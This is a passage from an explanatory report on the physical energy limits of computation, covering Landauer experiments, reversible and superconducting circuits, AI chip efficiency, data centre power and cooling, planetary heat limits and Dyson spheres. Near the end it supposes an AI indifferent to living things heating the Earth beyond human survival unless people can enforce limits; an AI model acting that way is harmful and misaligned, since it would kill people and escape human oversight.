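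Researchers have begun to study larger systems. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) used two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium containing thousands of atoms. They suddenly raised a barrier between the clouds and used interference patterns to reconstruct how the combined quantum state changed over the next few hundredths of a second. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its surroundings, then compared the changes in entropy, energy and correlations. The results agreed with a general form of Landauer's principle. Most of the entropy production came from growing correlations between the system and its surroundings, and very little from energy passing between them. The experiment didn't erase a bit, so it supports the theory behind the limit but doesn't show that a large memory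 can approach it.

The biggest gap between these experiments and a working processor is the energy used by the equipment. The published figures include only the work done on the bead, magnet or vortex. In a ten-second erasure, the Lyon group's laser emitted at least 0.15 joules of light, more than 10¹⁹ times the heat from the bead. This overhead doesn't affect their test of the limit, but an efficient processor would have to recover the energy in its control signals or share each signal among an enormous number of bits.

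Rolandi and colleagues list other sources of loss in real hardware, including precise timing, voltage switching, leaking currents and moving data. Together these usually raise the energy of a computation many orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. The experiments give good reason to think an AI could erase individual bits slowly using little more than kT ln 2 of energy per bit. Whether it could do the same throughout a large, fast machine depends on these other losses, which none of the experiments set out to reduce.

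## Reversible circuits that have been built and what holds them back

The single-bit experiments didn't count most of the energy their equipment used. The energy figure for a working circuit has to include it, because something must power millions of switches and keep them in step. Engineers have built reversible circuits since the 1990s. One that ran in August 2025 used about 30% less energy than ordinary switching would have, though theory allows far larger savings.

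### Why switching wastes energy

Nearly all chips today use CMOS, a way of building logic from two complementary kinds of transistor. Each gate's output connects to wires and other transistors, which together store charge like a capacitor. A high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. To write a 1, a transistor connects this capacitor to a supply at a fixed voltage V, and charge rushes in.

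If the capacitance is C, the supply delivers a charge of CV at voltage V, and therefore CV² of energy. The capacitor stores half of that energy, and the other half becomes heat in the transistor and wires, whatever their resistance. Writing a 0 later connects the capacitor to ground, and the stored half becomes heat too. Each switching therefore wastes ½CV².

The waste comes from the difference in voltage between the supply and the capacitor. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually, the capacitor can follow close behind it. Over a ramp that takes a time t, the current is CV/t, and a resistance R turns current² × R into heat every second, so

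loss = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) CV².

Engineers call this adiabatic charging. It works when the ramp time t is much longer than RC, roughly the time the capacitor takes to respond. Doubling t halves the energy lost, just as taking twice as long to drag a bead the same distance through water halves the energy lost to drag.

In a circuit with a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁵ farads, a voltage of 0.8 volts and a resistance of 10,000 ohms, abrupt switching wastes 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 110,000 times the Landauer limit at 300 kelvins. The resistance times the capacitance is 10⁻¹¹ seconds, so ramping the voltage over one nanosecond (10⁻⁹ seconds) wastes 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a fiftieth as much. The ramp would have to last about two microseconds for the loss to fall to the Landauer limit.

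After the ramp, the capacitor still holds ½CV² of energy. The circuit can recover most of this energy by lowering the supply voltage slowly, so that the charge flows back out. A resonator, such as a coil whose magnetic field stores and returns the energy, can supply both the rising and falling ramps. Hannah Earley, who proved the scaling law for reversible machines and co-founded the chip company Vaire Computing, compares the resonator to a swinging pendulum in Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology promises to solve the computing industry's energy crisis* (2025).

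Recovery works only if the supply is at the same voltage as the capacitor when a transistor connects them. If the capacitor holds a 1 and the supply is at zero, the stored energy turns to heat at once. The circuit therefore needs another copy of the bit, or the inputs that produced it, to control the connection. Ordinary logic has often overwritten both by then, whereas reversible logic keeps them until the energy is back in the resonator. Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*, simulated a multiplier that does this. Its supply charges the layers of logic one after another and then discharges them in reverse order, so each layer's inputs are still present when it discharges.

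### From the MIT chips to Ice River

Michael Frank and other researchers at MIT built working reversible chips in CMOS in the 1990s. Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) reports that the circuits recovered energy, but the power supply outside the chip wasted it. Extra components and longer wiring also used up some of the savings (Kahn, *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI says initial tests show*, 2025). Chip companies had little reason to fix these problems at the time. Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Kahn that greater efficiency was "coming for free" as transistors shrank.

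Frank now works at Vaire, which put the resonator on the chip itself. He says the company's test chip, Ice River, is the first to combine reversible logic with an on-chip resonant power supply, and that either one alone would save little energy (Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*).

Vaire measured two parts of the chip, an array of capacitors and an adder. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the results as recovery factors. Each factor is the energy a conventional driver would dissipate by switching the voltage abruptly, divided by the energy the resonator dissipated. A factor of 1 would mean no saving. The chip ran at 500 megahertz and was made with a 22-nanometre process, well behind the most advanced.

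| | Recovery factor | Energy used, compared with abrupt switching | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Capacitor array, measured | 1.77 | 56% | 44% |
| Adder, measured | 1.41 | 71% | 29% |

The 50% saving that Vaire announced in May 2025 came from the simulation, before anyone had tested the chip. The capacitor array performs no logic, so it mainly tests the resonator. The adder saved less, presumably because its transistors add resistance and other losses.

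The significance of the adder's 29% energy saving depends on what it was compared with. Science News describes the baseline as a regular chip doing the same computation, while Quantum Zeitgeist describes a standard square-wave driver, which could mean the same adder with a power supply that switches abruptly. Reversible adders generally contain more transistors than ordinary ones. If the baseline was the same adder, and that adder had twice the capacitance of an ordinary one, it would use 1.42 times as much energy as the ordinary adder even after the saving.

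Vaire's team put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised, Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*). Vaire's second chip is meant to compete on power, performance and area, and the company is aiming for one gigahertz. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Peddie reports in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* that the company's chips were still proofs of concept as of April 2026.

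Vaire announced in September 2026 that MIT Technology Review had included Earley in its 2026 list of innovators under 35. The accompanying profile, excerpted in Situational Intelligence's *This founder is teaching chips how to recycle (their energy)* (2026), contrasts her view that waste heat is a design choice with that of engineers who have treated it as inevitable. The Ice River measurements support her view for part of the heat, but the adder still turned most of the usual energy into heat.

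### Superconducting circuits

Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the Landauer limit. The leading design is the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, a superconducting loop containing two Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers that current can cross without resistance. As a clock current slowly rises, the current in the loop settles in one of two directions, which stand for 0 and 1, and a weak input current determines which. When the clock current falls, the loop returns to neutral. The gradual change wastes little energy, much as it did when physicists slowly reshaped the laser trap around a bead.

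In 2014 Naoki Takeuchi and colleagues at Yokohama National University built a reversible gate from these loops and showed that it worked in both directions. In 2021 a team led by their colleague Christopher Ayala reported MANA, a four-bit processor with more than 20,000 junctions. At five gigahertz, each junction uses about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per switch, 35 times the Landauer limit at its operating temperature of 4.2 kelvins. A refrigerator that uses four times the ideal work raises the total to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is still about 800 times less than one abrupt switching in the transistor example, although a gate contains several junctions. MANA's saving comes only from switching gradually, since most of its logic still discards information.

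The main drawback of these superconducting gates is their size. Each is tens of micrometres across, compared with tens of nanometres for a modern transistor, so a superconducting machine needs far more area for the same number of gates. An AI in a cold part of space wouldn't need the refrigerator, but it would still need the extra hardware.

### Leakage, resonators and clock signals

Transistors leak a little current even when they are switched off, which limits how far slowing down can help. Suppose the capacitor in the earlier example leaks one nanoampere at 0.8 volts, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. Longer ramps lose less energy to resistance but more to leakage, because the current leaks for longer.

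| Ramp time | Loss from resistance (joules) | Loss from leakage (joules) | Total, compared with abrupt switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nanoseconds | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 20% |
| 1 nanosecond | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.3% |
| 2.8 nanoseconds | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.4% |
| 10 nanoseconds | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.7% |
| 100 nanoseconds | 6.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 25% |

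The total is lowest when the two losses are equal. Cutting the leakage to a hundredth would cut this minimum to a tenth and make the best ramp ten times longer. Leakage therefore limits how slowly a circuit should run, much as upkeep does for a large reversible machine.

Leakage is partly a physical obstacle. Heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier in a transistor that is switched off. At room temperature, cutting this leakage to a tenth requires raising the barrier by about 0.06 volts. A higher barrier also makes the transistor conduct less well when it is on, unless the supply voltage rises too. Cooling the chip reduces leakage, and other switches, such as mechanical relays with an air gap, might hardly leak at all.

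Resonator losses look more like an engineering problem. A resonator's quality factor, Q, is 2π times the energy it holds divided by the energy it loses per cycle. Coils on a chip typically have a Q of about 10 to 20, so they lose roughly a quarter to a half of their energy every cycle. Vaire plans to use a microscopic vibrating device instead, which Boing Boing says is expected to recover 99.97% of the energy. That would require a Q of about 21,000. Earley expects a 4,000-fold improvement in efficiency within 10 to 15 years. If all of that came from recycling energy, the resonator and logic together could lose only 0.025% of it, but the planned resonator alone would lose 0.03%.

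The ramps must also reach every part of the chip in sync. Ordinary chips send their clock signal through amplifiers that restore its shape, but those amplifiers waste energy. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Vaire uses plain wiring instead, which distorts and weakens the ramps over long distances. This problem gets harder at one gigahertz. Designers also lack automated tools for such circuits, so Vaire laid out Ice River partly by hand.

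Lukac, Dueck and colleagues (2017), in *Building a Completely Reversible Computer*, add that a reversible computer has to exchange data with irreversible equipment. They argue that converting the inputs, reading the outputs and setting the control signals all use energy, including at least kT ln 2 for each input bit converted. That minimum seems too high, because copying a bit into blank memory erases nothing, and the machine has to use that energy only when it discards a copy. In any case, the total depends on how much data enters and leaves. It would be negligible for a proof search that runs for a year and outputs one theorem, but significant for a chip that exchanges data with ordinary memory at every step.

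### When erasing uses less energy

Bennett's method avoids an erasure by running part of the computation again, and each rerun loses some energy to resistance. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, worked out when a machine should erase instead. They treat a long serial computation as a line of checkpoints, only a few of which the machine can store at once. Computing a checkpoint from the previous one takes one unit of energy, as does removing it by running the same step backwards. Erasing it directly takes λ units.

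If λ is less than 1, the machine should erase every old checkpoint, and extra memory saves no energy. If λ is larger, the best plan for a long computation is to run a block of steps reversibly, erase one checkpoint, and repeat. With room for four checkpoints and a λ of 8, the best block is four steps long. It takes nine reversible moves and one erasure, which use 17 units of energy, or 4.25 per step. Erasing every checkpoint would use 9 units per step.

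In the transistor example, suppose computing each bit of a checkpoint takes ten one-nanosecond ramps, and discarding the bit abruptly wastes 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Then λ is 5. With room for eight checkpoints, the best block is seven steps long and uses about 2.6 units of energy per step, compared with 6 for erasing every time. If each bit took a hundred ramps, λ would fall to 0.5, and erasing every time would use the least energy. Thumann and Soloveichik find that at a λ of 5, a machine that erases as rarely as its memory allows can use more energy than one that never computes backwards.

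A slower clock favours reversibility, since a slow reversible step wastes very little energy while an erasure still gives off at least the Landauer limit in heat. A deadline favours erasing, because the reversible schedule contains more steps, so each must run faster and waste more. The model leaves out the energy for wiring, clock signals and storing bits. Including leakage from stored checkpoints would probably shift the balance further towards erasing.

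No resonator, however good, removes these physical limits. A machine with finite memory and a finite clock speed has to waste some energy even if its components are otherwise perfect. But the waste can be small. At very slow clock speeds, a machine with room for eight checkpoints needs to erase only one in every 64 steps.

### Will it pay?

Frank and Earley think that AI will make reversible chips worthwhile because so much of its work can run in parallel. By the scaling law, two reversible chips at half speed can do the work of one at full speed for half the power. Rodolfo Rosini, Vaire's chief executive, told Kahn that earlier projects had tried to match general-purpose processors, where slow clocks are a serious handicap. Vaire's design resembles a graphics processor, which divides its work among thousands of small units. The company states on its website its "deep belief" that all computation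 will be reversible within 15 years.

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the energy efficiency of brains and computers, is sceptical of reversible computing. He argues that reversible hardware needs far more area than conventional hardware to do the same work, and that its programming model is more restrictive than the one that made parallel computing hard to adopt. He has offered to bet that reversible computing won't become a multibillion-dollar industry before artificial general intelligence arrives.

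His point about area is strong at present prices, because extra chip area costs money. If energy and cooling make up a fifth of the cost of a computation, even a chip that uses no energy saves money only when its hardware costs less than 1.25 times as much per operation. A chip that needed twice the area and ran at half the speed would have about four times the hardware cost, so even if it used no energy, it would save money only if energy and cooling made up more than three quarters of the original cost. Cooler chips can sit closer together, but Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that packing in more of them also raises the cost.

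The programming objection seems weaker. Earley doubts that anyone but her will ever write reversible software from scratch, so Vaire builds reversibility into the chip and keeps the interface conventional, which could let existing programs run unchanged. Chanavat and Srinivasan note that Frank's generalized theory also permits operations that engineers use but the traditional theory rules out. But a chip with a conventional interface must discard information wherever a reversible block meets ordinary software, so it would lose some of the potential savings. Thumann and Soloveichik's result suggests this may not matter much, because erasing once per block is often best anyway.

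Anderson told Kahn that a significant step would be for a chip with reversible circuits and an energy-recycling clock to beat a conventional chip that uses a standard circuit style and ordinary clocking on the same computation. The comparison should count the resonator, leakage and clock wiring. It should also allow the conventional chip to run more slowly, because a slower chip can use a lower voltage, and halving the voltage cuts CV² to a quarter. A commercial reversible chip would also have to match the conventional chip's cost per operation. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, though he thinks it still faces a challenge.

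Measuring a chip's loss per operation across a wide range of clock speeds would be more useful for predicting what an AI could eventually build. If the loss kept halving each time the speed halved, over a hundredfold range or more, it would show that large circuits can follow the scaling law. Ice River's published results are for one speed, so they can't establish this.

Cannell's bet also concerns only the years before general AI. He could easily win it even if a later AI found reversible hardware worth building. An AI that could make chips easily from plentiful material, but had little power or radiator area, might accept four times the hardware to save most of the energy. The same AI might prefer small, fast, irreversible chips near a bright star with few usable minerals.

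## How far present AI hardware is from the limits and what it consumes

Nearly every AI chip on sale computes irreversibly, so the Landauer limit applies to it, but no chip comes close to that limit. For an 8-bit operation, a leading 2026 chip uses about four million times the minimum energy the limit allows, assuming the operation erases ten bits. The companies that build AI use more power every year, even though chips keep getting more efficient.

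### Operations per joule

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, published preliminary peak speeds for its Rubin processor in June 2026. The chip's power rating has reportedly risen from 1,800 to 2,300 watts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*). The chip's efficiency is its speed divided by its power.

| Length of the numbers | Peak operations per second | Operations per joule |
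|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹² |
| 8 bits | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 7.6 × 10¹² |
| 4 bits | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹³ |

In February 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule and that the limit without reversible computing is about 3 × 10¹⁹, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude higher. Rubin, a newer chip, is still 6.6 orders of magnitude below that limit when using 8-bit numbers, so their estimate for current chips was probably a little high for 8-bit operations.

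Rubin performs only about a quarter more 16-bit operations per joule than the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip in 2023. Much of the recent progress has come from computing with shorter numbers. That can't go on for long, because 4 bits is already close to the shortest useful length.

A data centre also has to power ordinary processors, networks and cooling. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a site built with NVIDIA's previous generation of chips draws 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips alone. With the same overhead, Rubin would perform about 3 × 10¹² 8-bit operations for each joule the site uses. NVIDIA advertises more than twice as many for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips. That site would have 2,500 watts per chip to run all its equipment, barely more than the chip's own reported rating, so the chips probably couldn't all run at peak speed at once.

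### How many bits does an operation erase?

The ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ depends on an 8-bit operation erasing about ten bits. That figure is reasonable for an ideal device that turns two numbers into one in a single step, but real circuits use many small gates, each of which discards information separately.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a standard circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers, which has 16 AND gates and 12 small adders. If each of these 28 parts erases one bit, a multiplication erases 28 bits. Counting transistors instead, Ho and colleagues estimate that at least 30 must switch for each 4-bit operation, and perhaps 3,000 once the control circuitry is included. The same multiplier design for 8-bit numbers has 120 parts. Floating-point formats can use a smaller multiplier, because some of the bits only set the number's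 scale, but they need extra circuitry to line numbers up before adding them.

Ten bit erasures per operation can also be too high an estimate. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers takes two billion operations. The inputs hold 16 million bits and the result about eight million. A machine that worked reversibly until the end and then discarded the inputs would therefore need to erase only about eight million bits, or 0.004 per operation. The table applies the Landauer limit at 300 kelvins to each count. It treats every transistor switch as one erasure, which probably overstates the number of independent bits lost.

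| Assumption about an 8-bit operation | Bits erased | Most operations per joule | Multiple of Rubin's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix product, reversible until the end | 0.004 | 9 × 10²² | 11 billion |
| Davidson and colleagues | 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 million |
| One bit per part of a simple multiplier | 120 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 380,000 |
| Many switches, including control circuitry | 12,000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | 3,800 |

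For irreversible chips built from ordinary gates, the ceiling on improvement is therefore more plausibly 5.6 orders of magnitude than 6.5. Even the lower figure assumes that each erasure uses only kT ln 2 of energy. Ho and colleagues think a reliable transistor needs at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per switch, about ten times that amount, which would reduce the possible gain to about 36,000-fold.

### Where the energy goes

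Arithmetic uses only part of a chip's energy. The table compares each estimate that Ho and colleagues collected for modern processors with the Landauer limit for one bit at 300 kelvins.

| Task | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
| Moving a bit across the chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
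| Reading a bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

Reading one 16-bit number from main memory takes as much energy as about 530 operations on it. A chip therefore has to reuse each number hundreds of times before arithmetic takes more energy than reading from memory. The H100 uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation at full power, and only about a fifth of that seems to go to arithmetic.

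Wires use so much energy because they store charge, just as transistors do. A wire's capacitance depends mainly on its length and hardly changes when engineers make it thinner. Chips contain kilometres of wire, so as transistors have shrunk, wires have taken a growing share of the chip's energy use. Leakage once looked like an even bigger problem. At the rates measured in some older transistors, the H100's 80 billion transistors would together leak about 520 watts, most of the chip's 700-watt rating. Newer, fin-shaped transistors could cut that to about a hundredth of a watt.

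Bergach (2026), in *The Price of Remembering*, proposes a general formula for these losses. It adds up the losses from performing operations, from holding each bit in fast memory for as long as it stays there, and from moving bits between levels of memory. Each time a program reuses a value, the machine must have kept it, fetched it again or recomputed it. Bergach proves that whichever option has the smallest loss sets a minimum for that use. The minimums for different uses add up.

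Bergach estimated the energy needed to hold data by simulating a processor whose data circulate around rings. The simulation used 45-nanometre technology, which is many generations old, and nobody built the chip. About four fifths of the energy for holding data drove the clock signal, which suggests that recycling clock energy, as reversible chips do, could save a lot even if the logic stays irreversible.

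Most language models use attention, a method that reads stored data about every earlier token (a word or part of a word) to produce the next one. The energy for fetching these data grows with the square of the text's length, and Bergach calculates that it exceeds the energy for arithmetic at around 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. A model that compressed its past into a fixed amount of memory would avoid this quadratic growth, but could lose details needed later. Unlike the Landauer limit, these energy demands aren't laws of physics. Bergach assumes that fast memory always needs power to hold data, and acknowledges that fast memory that could hold data without power, or reversible logic, would change the result.

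Ho and colleagues calculated how efficient a chip could become without such a change. They estimated ranges for the energy per switch, the number of switches, and the length, capacitance and voltage of the wires, then drew random values from those ranges. Their central estimate for the best possible chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. After adjusting for the length of the numbers, they found this was about 207 times the H100's efficiency. By the same estimate, Rubin's efficiency could improve about 170-fold with 16-bit numbers and 310-fold with 4-bit numbers.

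Lower voltage would provide much of the estimated 200-fold gain. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but it would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues doubt that anyone could build complex logic from such poor switches, so they assume at least 0.1 volts. Their estimate excludes reversible circuits, light-based connections and chips that compute inside their memory, so the 200-fold limit wouldn't apply to an AI that could build those.

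### What AI companies are buying

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand. The estimate assumes every chip runs at full power, so actual use is lower.

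The largest AI data centers now need about a gigawatt each. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a site in New Carlisle that Anthropic and Amazon share at 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, and Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These figures are estimates, many based on satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

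Individual companies are growing even faster than the industry's largest data centres. OpenAI's computing power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

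Electricity is a small part of these companies' costs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site cost $35.8 billion to build. Electricity to run it at full capacity for five years would cost about $5.8 billion, assuming ten cents per kilowatt-hour and that the whole site uses 40% more power than its computers alone. Companies therefore have good reason to run expensive chips fast and accept the extra heat, especially since newer chips will make the current ones obsolete within a few years.

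Companies also buy computation because people pay for it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. Servers often sit partly idle because they have to be ready for users' requests. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI servers answering requests will run at about 20% of their capability in 2030, compared with 80% for those training new models. A computation-hungry AI would always have work for idle servers, so it could do a lot more computing before it needed to build anything. The present expansion shows how firms respond to customers, competitors and investors, but it's weak evidence about what an AI would want for itself.

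### Does efficiency save energy?

The energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Those two rates imply that computation per watt at the largest sites grows by about 43% a year, close to the figure for hardware. Added power therefore accounts for more of the growth in capacity than efficiency does.

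Mytton reports in *Data center energy and AI in 2025* that AI servers in the United States used 2 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2017 and 40 in 2023. Smith and colleagues estimate that all US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and project 649 in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. Ostrovsky concludes that larger models and growing demand have outweighed the energy savings from better hardware and software.

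It's harder to tell whether efficiency caused any of this growth. In the Jevons paradox, using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), an essay on waste heat, treats the paradox as a guarantee that markets will try to use up any energy that AI saves. But on the figures for Colossus 2, electricity makes up about 14% of the combined cost of building and powering the site, so halving the energy per operation would make computation only about 7% cheaper. A company's energy use would rise only if that saving led it to more than double its computing, which seems unlikely.

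Efficiency matters more when a company can't get more power. Ostrovsky reports that grid connections have delayed many new data centres. A company with a fixed 100-megawatt connection and plenty of customers will use all 100 megawatts whatever chips it owns. More efficient chips will let it do more computation without changing the site's energy use, though the extra revenue may help pay for another site. Better models and new customers have probably contributed more to the growth in total energy use than lower electricity costs per operation.

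An AI with a fixed task would behave differently from these companies. If its hardware became 40% more efficient, it could finish the task with 29% less energy and leave the saved energy unused.

### An early argument that energy would prevent superintelligence

In 2023, Stiefel and Coggan argued in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* that computers' energy use would prevent superintelligence. They reasoned that a superintelligent system would have to outperform a large population of humans, and that chips are orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than brains, so it would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than industrial society has. They limited the claim to current computer architectures and the foreseeable future, and suggested imitating biology as a way round the problem.

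Later events have weakened the argument. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 160 years. In the middle of that year, AI was using only a few percent of US electricity, according to Ostrovsky. The premise about efficiency also looks doubtful for many tasks. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model. A human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, uses that much in under two minutes. If a person would need ten minutes to write an equally good answer, the chatbot uses less energy than the person's brain alone.

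AI agents that work for hours use much more energy than a chatbot, and brains may still be more efficient at learning from little data. But comparing AI with the whole human population no longer produces an impossible number. The 30 gigawatts needed to run every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would power about 1.5 billion brains.

### Cooling on the ground and in orbit

In a modern AI data centre, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and passes its heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors. NVIDIA designed its newest racks to take in coolant at 45°C. That is warmer than the air in most places, so outdoor air can cool the liquid without a refrigerator, which leaves more of the site's electricity for computing.

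A data centre in orbit would have to shed its heat through radiators. Zhu and Zhu expect gigawatt-scale sites to need several square kilometres of them. The radiator formula gives the following areas for one gigawatt, assuming a black surface that radiates from one side and absorbs nothing.

| Radiator temperature | Watts shed per square metre | Area for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kelvins | 459 | 2.2 square kilometres |
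| 318 kelvins (45°C) | 580 | 1.7 square kilometres |
| 373 kelvins (100°C) | 1,100 | 0.9 square kilometres |

A flat panel that radiates from both sides needs half as much material, so about 1.1 square kilometres would be enough at 300 kelvins. At five kilograms per square metre, it would weigh about 5,500 tonnes. In a low orbit it would need to be somewhat larger, because it would also absorb heat from the Earth and perhaps from the Sun. Running the chips hotter allows a smaller radiator, but the radiator has to stay cooler than the chips, which rarely operate above about 100°C.

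Cooling makes orbital computing bulky but doesn't rule it out, and the solar collectors would probably be larger than the radiator. Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so collectors that turned a quarter of it into electricity would have to cover 2.9 square kilometres to supply a gigawatt.

Zhu and Zhu see orbit as a way to keep computing's heat away from the Earth, though they note that each launch also adds heat. That heat could be small compared with the heat avoided. If launching a kilogram released a billion joules and that kilogram then supported 100 watts of computing, the satellite would offset its launch heat in about four months. Over several years, it would avoid far more heat than the launch added, as long as the computing would otherwise have run on the ground using power from burning fuel or nuclear fission.

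### How much heat the Earth can shed

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates nearly the same amount into space, as if it were a black surface at 255 kelvins. The ground is warmer than that because the atmosphere traps heat. Radiation grows with the fourth power of temperature, so to shed 1.6% more heat, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, the planet has to warm by about 0.4%, or one kelvin. Feedbacks such as more water vapour would probably more than double the warming.

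At the Landauer limit, 2 × 10¹⁵ watts would be enough for about 7 × 10³⁵ erasures per second at 300 kelvins, or 7 × 10³⁴ operations per second at ten erasures per operation. Sites full of Rubin chips would perform only about 6 × 10²⁷ operations per second while producing the same heat. On a planet with a fixed heat allowance, better chips could therefore increase computation about ten million times.

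AI is still far below this limit. Thirty gigawatts of added heat would warm the planet by about 15 millionths of a kelvin before feedbacks. But only 16 doublings separate 30 gigawatts from 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, so if AI's power use kept doubling every year, it would reach that level in the early 2040s. Something else, such as a shortage of chips, money or power stations, would probably slow the growth first.

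Whether the limit applies depends on the energy source. Solar and wind power mostly redirect heat that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, as Zhu and Zhu explain, although dark collectors on bright ground absorb some extra. Fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat, as would power beamed from space. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on the Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. That would be roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, half the sunlight the planet absorbs. If fusion reactors supplied the same power, the simple estimate above implies about 30 kelvins of warming before feedbacks.

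Cooling would then become the limit long before fuel did. The deuterium in the oceans could release roughly 10³¹ joules through fusion, enough to supply 2 × 10¹⁵ watts for more than a hundred million years. An AI with working fusion reactors and instructions to keep the Earth habitable would therefore gain nothing from another tonne of deuterium, but a great deal from a way to get heat off the planet.

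An AI that didn't care about living things could let the Earth get hotter. If it added as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, the temperature at which the Earth radiates would rise by 19%, from 255 to about 303 kelvins, and the surface would be hotter still. Chips could still work in that heat, but people and most ecosystems could not survive it. The heat limit protects people only if the AI also wants a cool planet or if people can enforce the limit. Even an AI that ignored the limit would eventually gain more by building elsewhere, because the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

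## Model calculations for a computer built around a star

An AI that outgrew the Earth could surround the Sun with computers and run them on the Sun's entire output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Wright calculated the most computation such a Dyson sphere could do at the Landauer limit. He found that once the sphere catches most of the starlight, making it bigger adds little computation.

### The most a Dyson sphere could compute

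Wright's sphere is a thin shell of radius R around a star of radius R⋆. It collects starlight on the inside, computes with the energy and radiates the heat from the outside. It can't store the energy, because at these powers it would soon get hot enough to come apart. It must therefore radiate as much power as the star supplies, which fixes its temperature T. A star with a surface temperature of T⋆ gives off 4πR⋆²σT⋆⁴ watts and the shell gives off 4πR²σT⁴, so

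T = T⋆ √(R⋆/R).

Quadrupling the radius halves the temperature.

The sphere can erase bits only as fast as its radiation removes their entropy. Light of power L from a surface at temperature T carries away (4/3)L/T of entropy per second. That is a third more than the same heat would add to a bath at that temperature, because light has pressure as well as energy. But the starlight brings in (4/3)L/T⋆ of its own, so the computer can use only the difference. Dividing that difference by k ln 2, the entropy of one bit, gives

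rate = (4/3) × L/(k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T⋆).

Substituting the expression for T gives Wright's formula:

rate = (4/3) × L/(kT⋆ ln 2) × (√(R/R⋆) − 1).

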